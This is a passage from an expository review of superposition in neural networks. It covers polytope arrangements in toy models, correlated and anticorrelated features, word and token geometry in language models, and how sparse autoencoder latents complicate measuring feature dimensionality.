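Guo and colleagues call the change from partial to full representation a phase transition, but it differs from the switches in small models. In the two-feature model and the broken pentagon, the best arrangement jumps when a change in the data makes a different minimum the lowest. In Chen and colleagues' Bayesian analysis, a different polygon becomes the most probable as the number of examples changes. During training, the weights move from one plateau to another while the data and the network's size stay fixed. In Guo and colleagues' theory, a single minimum moves continuously as the width changes, until no features are left out. Only the rate at which the stored fraction grows changes abruptly,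 and strictly speaking this happens only in the limit of very large networks.

Large networks can also do well without arranging features in small polytopes. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study the same ReLU model with features that are either 0 or 1. They prove that the network almost always identifies exactly which features are active if the directions form a nearly tight frame, all the overlaps are small, and the average number of active features is at most on the order of m/log n. This limit is close to Guo and colleagues' condition for storing all the features.

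By that standard, an antipodal pair is the worst possible choice, because its overlap has the largest possible magnitude. It works in the toy model only because the overlap is negative. Large frames cannot rely on negative overlaps as much. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that when more than m + 1 unit directions form a tight frame with overlaps of equal magnitude, positive and negative overlaps are fairly balanced for all but at most one feature. A wide network that spreads its features evenly has to keep every overlap small instead.

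## Realistic data and language models: do the shapes appear there?

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but they considered the geometry and the jumps during training "much more uncertain". Their cleanest shapes came from independent features of equal importance and sparsity, and real features almost certainly aren't like that. Because the pentagon had deformed gradually before it collapsed, they had some hope that real arrangements might be distorted versions of the toy shapes, though they said they were far from a theory of those arrangements.

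Feature independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A text that mentions January is more likely than most to mention February, and a picture with fur often has ears too.

### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained small models on groups of related features. In a correlated group, all the features were active on the same inputs, though their values varied independently. In an anticorrelated group, only one feature could be active at a time.

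Correlated features take perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, they lie close together, because positive interference does less harm between features that are active at the same time. With even less room, they merge. For two features a and b, the network stores only the combination (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tend to overlap instead, especially in opposite directions, where the ReLU can remove the interference.

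In one experiment, a network with three dimensions represented six features in two correlated groups of three. It tended to arrange them as an octahedron with features from different groups at opposite corners, so the features within each group were perpendicular. In another experiment, six features formed three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, although six independent features don't form a hexagon in this model. As the features became denser, the members of each pair gradually merged, until the result matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

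### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues argue that these experiments missed an important case. Merging two correlated features loses information if they still vary a good deal separately. But when many features vary together, a few dimensions can capture most of their variation, and the overlaps between features then help to reconstruct them.

The first demonstration of this used 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, like the months. Neighbouring features often occurred together and distant ones rarely did. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features fit as perpendicular antipodal pairs. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. Data based on a figure of eight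 or a sphere gave a similar change from the linear arrangement to a sparser pattern of overlaps.

The circle works because the features predict one another. Suppose two numbers determine how far all 12 features are from their averages, and the features are spaced evenly around the circle. The best linear network then gives each direction a squared length of 1/6. A feature's own value supplies a sixth of its readout, and the other features supply the rest. Together, these contributions add up to exactly the right value, so there is no error for a ReLU to remove. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

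For a more realistic test, they removed very common words, such as prepositions, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the 2022 toy model on about 1.6 million of these inputs. The features were therefore known, but their frequencies and correlations came from real text.

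With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they became distinct again when the researchers added weight decay. Filtering out interference requires each stored word to have a direction of length about 1, so storing all 10,000 this way needs a total squared length of about 10,000. A linear projection onto 200 dimensions needs only 200. Weight decay therefore favours the arrangement that uses correlations. (The average m/‖W‖²_F from the 2022 experiments would equal 1 for this projection, as if no features shared dimensions.)

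The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, matching the circle that PCA found in the data. None of their directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its readout was only about 0.2 instead of 1, and adding words such as "December" raised it. In 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. When "December" appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false positive for "Christmas".

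Most of the words that the network recovered well still needed filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 4,073 words that required a nonlinear decoder and 522, the most frequent, that a linear decoder could recover. But the antipodal pairs they report come from the artificial data, and in the text data they emphasise clusters and circles.

The structure also depended on how much of the network's capacity each group of words had. As the network became wider, the months' directions became perpendicular to one another and their circle disappeared, while the rarer Roman numerals kept their order up to larger widths. Even poorly stored words, for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance, clustered by meaning, apparently because they shared directions with more frequent words.

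Clusters and the circle of months also appeared when Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict which words had already occurred in a text. This setup is closer to a real language model, but the task still rewards the network for keeping a list of words.

### Circles that come from the task

Some circles appear even when the data has no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once, but the first network still formed circles and the second formed a map.

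Their explanation distinguishes features that mark the presence of something, such as the word "cat", from features that carry a value, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. If a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting those two values gives a circle, even if no features share dimensions. In the city network, two linear readouts predicted the coordinates of cities withheld from fitting, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only those two directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

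A circle in a trained network could therefore come either from overlapping features that occur together or from a value the network uses in its computation. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the order around the circle matches how often the items occur together in the data.

### Overlaps between tokens

The final layer of a real language model has a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and anyone can inspect these vectors without first searching for features. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the model's hidden state. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treated the tokens as features and measured the overlaps between their vectors in four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The models ranged from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

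These models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most several thousand hidden dimensions. No token's vector had a length near zero, so the models represented every token in superposition. After rescaling every vector to length one, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The measurements were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them. The width-dependent part of the models' loss fell approximately as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the 1/m that Liu and colleagues' toy model predicts.

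Average squared overlaps of about 1/m are not evidence of polytopes, because random directions have them too. The m squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/m, as does the vector's squared overlap with any fixed direction. Perpendicular antipodal pairs also fit the trend. With m such pairs, each vector has a squared overlap of 1 with its partner and 0 with the other 2m − 2 vectors, which gives an average of 1/(2m − 1). Telling these arrangements apart would require looking at the distribution of overlaps, since a few large ones among many zeros would suggest small blocks, while random directions produce many small ones. Liu and colleagues compared the spread of overlaps with that of random vectors only in their toy models.

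If a language model represents 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions, most of them cannot belong to the small shapes seen in the toy model. Feature dimensionalities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the tokens can average at most 0.08 each. A feature in a pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5, so at most 10,000 tokens could be in pentagons, and that would leave nothing for the other 40,000.

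Other features could still be arranged differently. A token's vector may combine several of them, as Arora and colleagues argued for the senses of "tie". Tokens are also far from independent. Liu and colleagues note that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which should bring their vectors closer together.

### Clusters, circles, simplices and curves

The structures researchers have found in language models mostly reflect meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which Prieto and colleagues cite, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported that related features cluster together instead of spreading out to avoid interference. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues described circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. The experiments with Wikipedia text reproduce both patterns by compressing correlated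 words. This makes correlation a plausible cause, but it doesn't show that the language models formed their clusters and circles the same way.

Some researchers took the circles as evidence against the view that each feature has a single direction. Prieto and colleagues disagree, because their months started as 12 separate features and formed a circle only as a group. Shi and colleagues list another exception to that view, citing a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues that some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces or lines, called manifolds. A quantity that changes gradually along a curve has no fixed set of corners to count.

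*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes categories as simplices, the finding that sounds most like the toy model. A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. The four corners of a tetrahedron might stand for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles. Prieto and colleagues point out that these simplices differ from the regular polytopes in the 2022 toy model.

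In the toy model with independent features, the four features that form a tetrahedron are unrelated. They share three dimensions because the model is short of dimensions, and any other four features could have taken their place. In Park and colleagues' simplices, the corners are grouped because they are alternatives within one category. A simplex can also form without a shortage of dimensions. The tips of four perpendicular vectors of equal length are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, even though the vectors don't overlap. Both explanations could apply in some cases, since mutually exclusive categories are anticorrelated and the toy model tends to give anticorrelated features opposing directions. A tetrahedron of four unrelated features would be much better evidence of packing.

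### The search for antipodal pairs

Finding such a group would require a list of the model's features. The usual tool for making one is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope it corresponds to a feature of the model.

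*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) provides the closest direct evidence. It reports that many latents active on more than a tenth of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B, form pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. The paper scores each latent by how nearly opposite it is to its best partner, with 1 as the maximum, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same trend appears in GPT-2 Small and with a second type of autoencoder.

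These pairs look like the toy model's, but two features share a dimension in the toy model because both are rare, whereas in Gemma, the more often a latent was active, the more likely it was to have an opposite partner. Sun and colleagues interpret each pair as two latents that represent a single line. For example, one pair near the end of the network tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. This pair involves no superposition because it represents one variable in one dimension.

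The lines seem to come from the model. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the frequent latents and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, it learned almost no frequent latents. But the division into pairs comes from the autoencoder, whose latents cannot be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a variable that moves in both directions. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) notes that the pairs disappear when latents may take negative values. Dorrell also shows that for a single variable and a small sparsity penalty, the best autoencoder uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise.

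*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a dictionary recovered from the image model DINO, where "left" and "right" have opposite directions, as do "white" and "black". Here too, each pair is two ends of one property rather than two unrelated features packed together.

Autoencoders can also hide genuine antipodal pairs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a test against known features in which dictionary directions matched both members of a pair almost perfectly but became active for only one. Comparing directions made the other member look recovered, although the autoencoder never responded to it. A more accurate autoencoder doesn't fix this, because it only learns the line the pair shares more precisely.

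### Why nobody can simply calculate the fractions

No one appears to have published a measurement of feature dimensionality across the features recovered from a language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) says that measuring superposition in general "remains unexplored". It proposes using autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively uses, but this count doesn't show what shapes the features form.

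The formula for D_i is easy to apply in the toy model, where the feature directions are known. In a language model, the directions have to be estimated, and a missing or duplicated feature changes the result. Suppose a feature is perpendicular to all the others, so its dimensionality is 1. If an autoencoder splits it into two nearly identical latents, each has a dimensionality of about 1/2, like a member of an antipodal pair. If the autoencoder instead misses one member of a real antipodal pair, the other member's dimensionality rises from 1/2 to 1.

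Such splitting is common. In Dorrell's example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into separate latents for digits and letters in a larger dictionary. No dictionary size is an obvious stopping point, because with a wide enough dictionary one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. Sun and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. The average dimensionality of a latent could be at most 0.14 with the smaller dictionary and 0.07 with the larger one, although the model is the same.

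The angles between latents also depend on how many latents the autoencoder may use at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this with 50 known features in 40 dimensions and found that the recovered directions overlapped least when this number was about the same as the number of features active at once. Other settings added overlaps that the true features did not have.

Even with a perfect list of features, a total dimensionality close to the number of dimensions would not distinguish a circle of related words from triangles of unrelated ones. The 12 correlated features spaced evenly on a circle each have a dimensionality of 1/6, which adds up to exactly 2, the number of dimensions they occupy. The best linear network always reaches this limit, because its directions form a tight frame whatever the data represent.

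Good scores on the usual tests also don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests. The angles between such directions would mostly reflect the random start.
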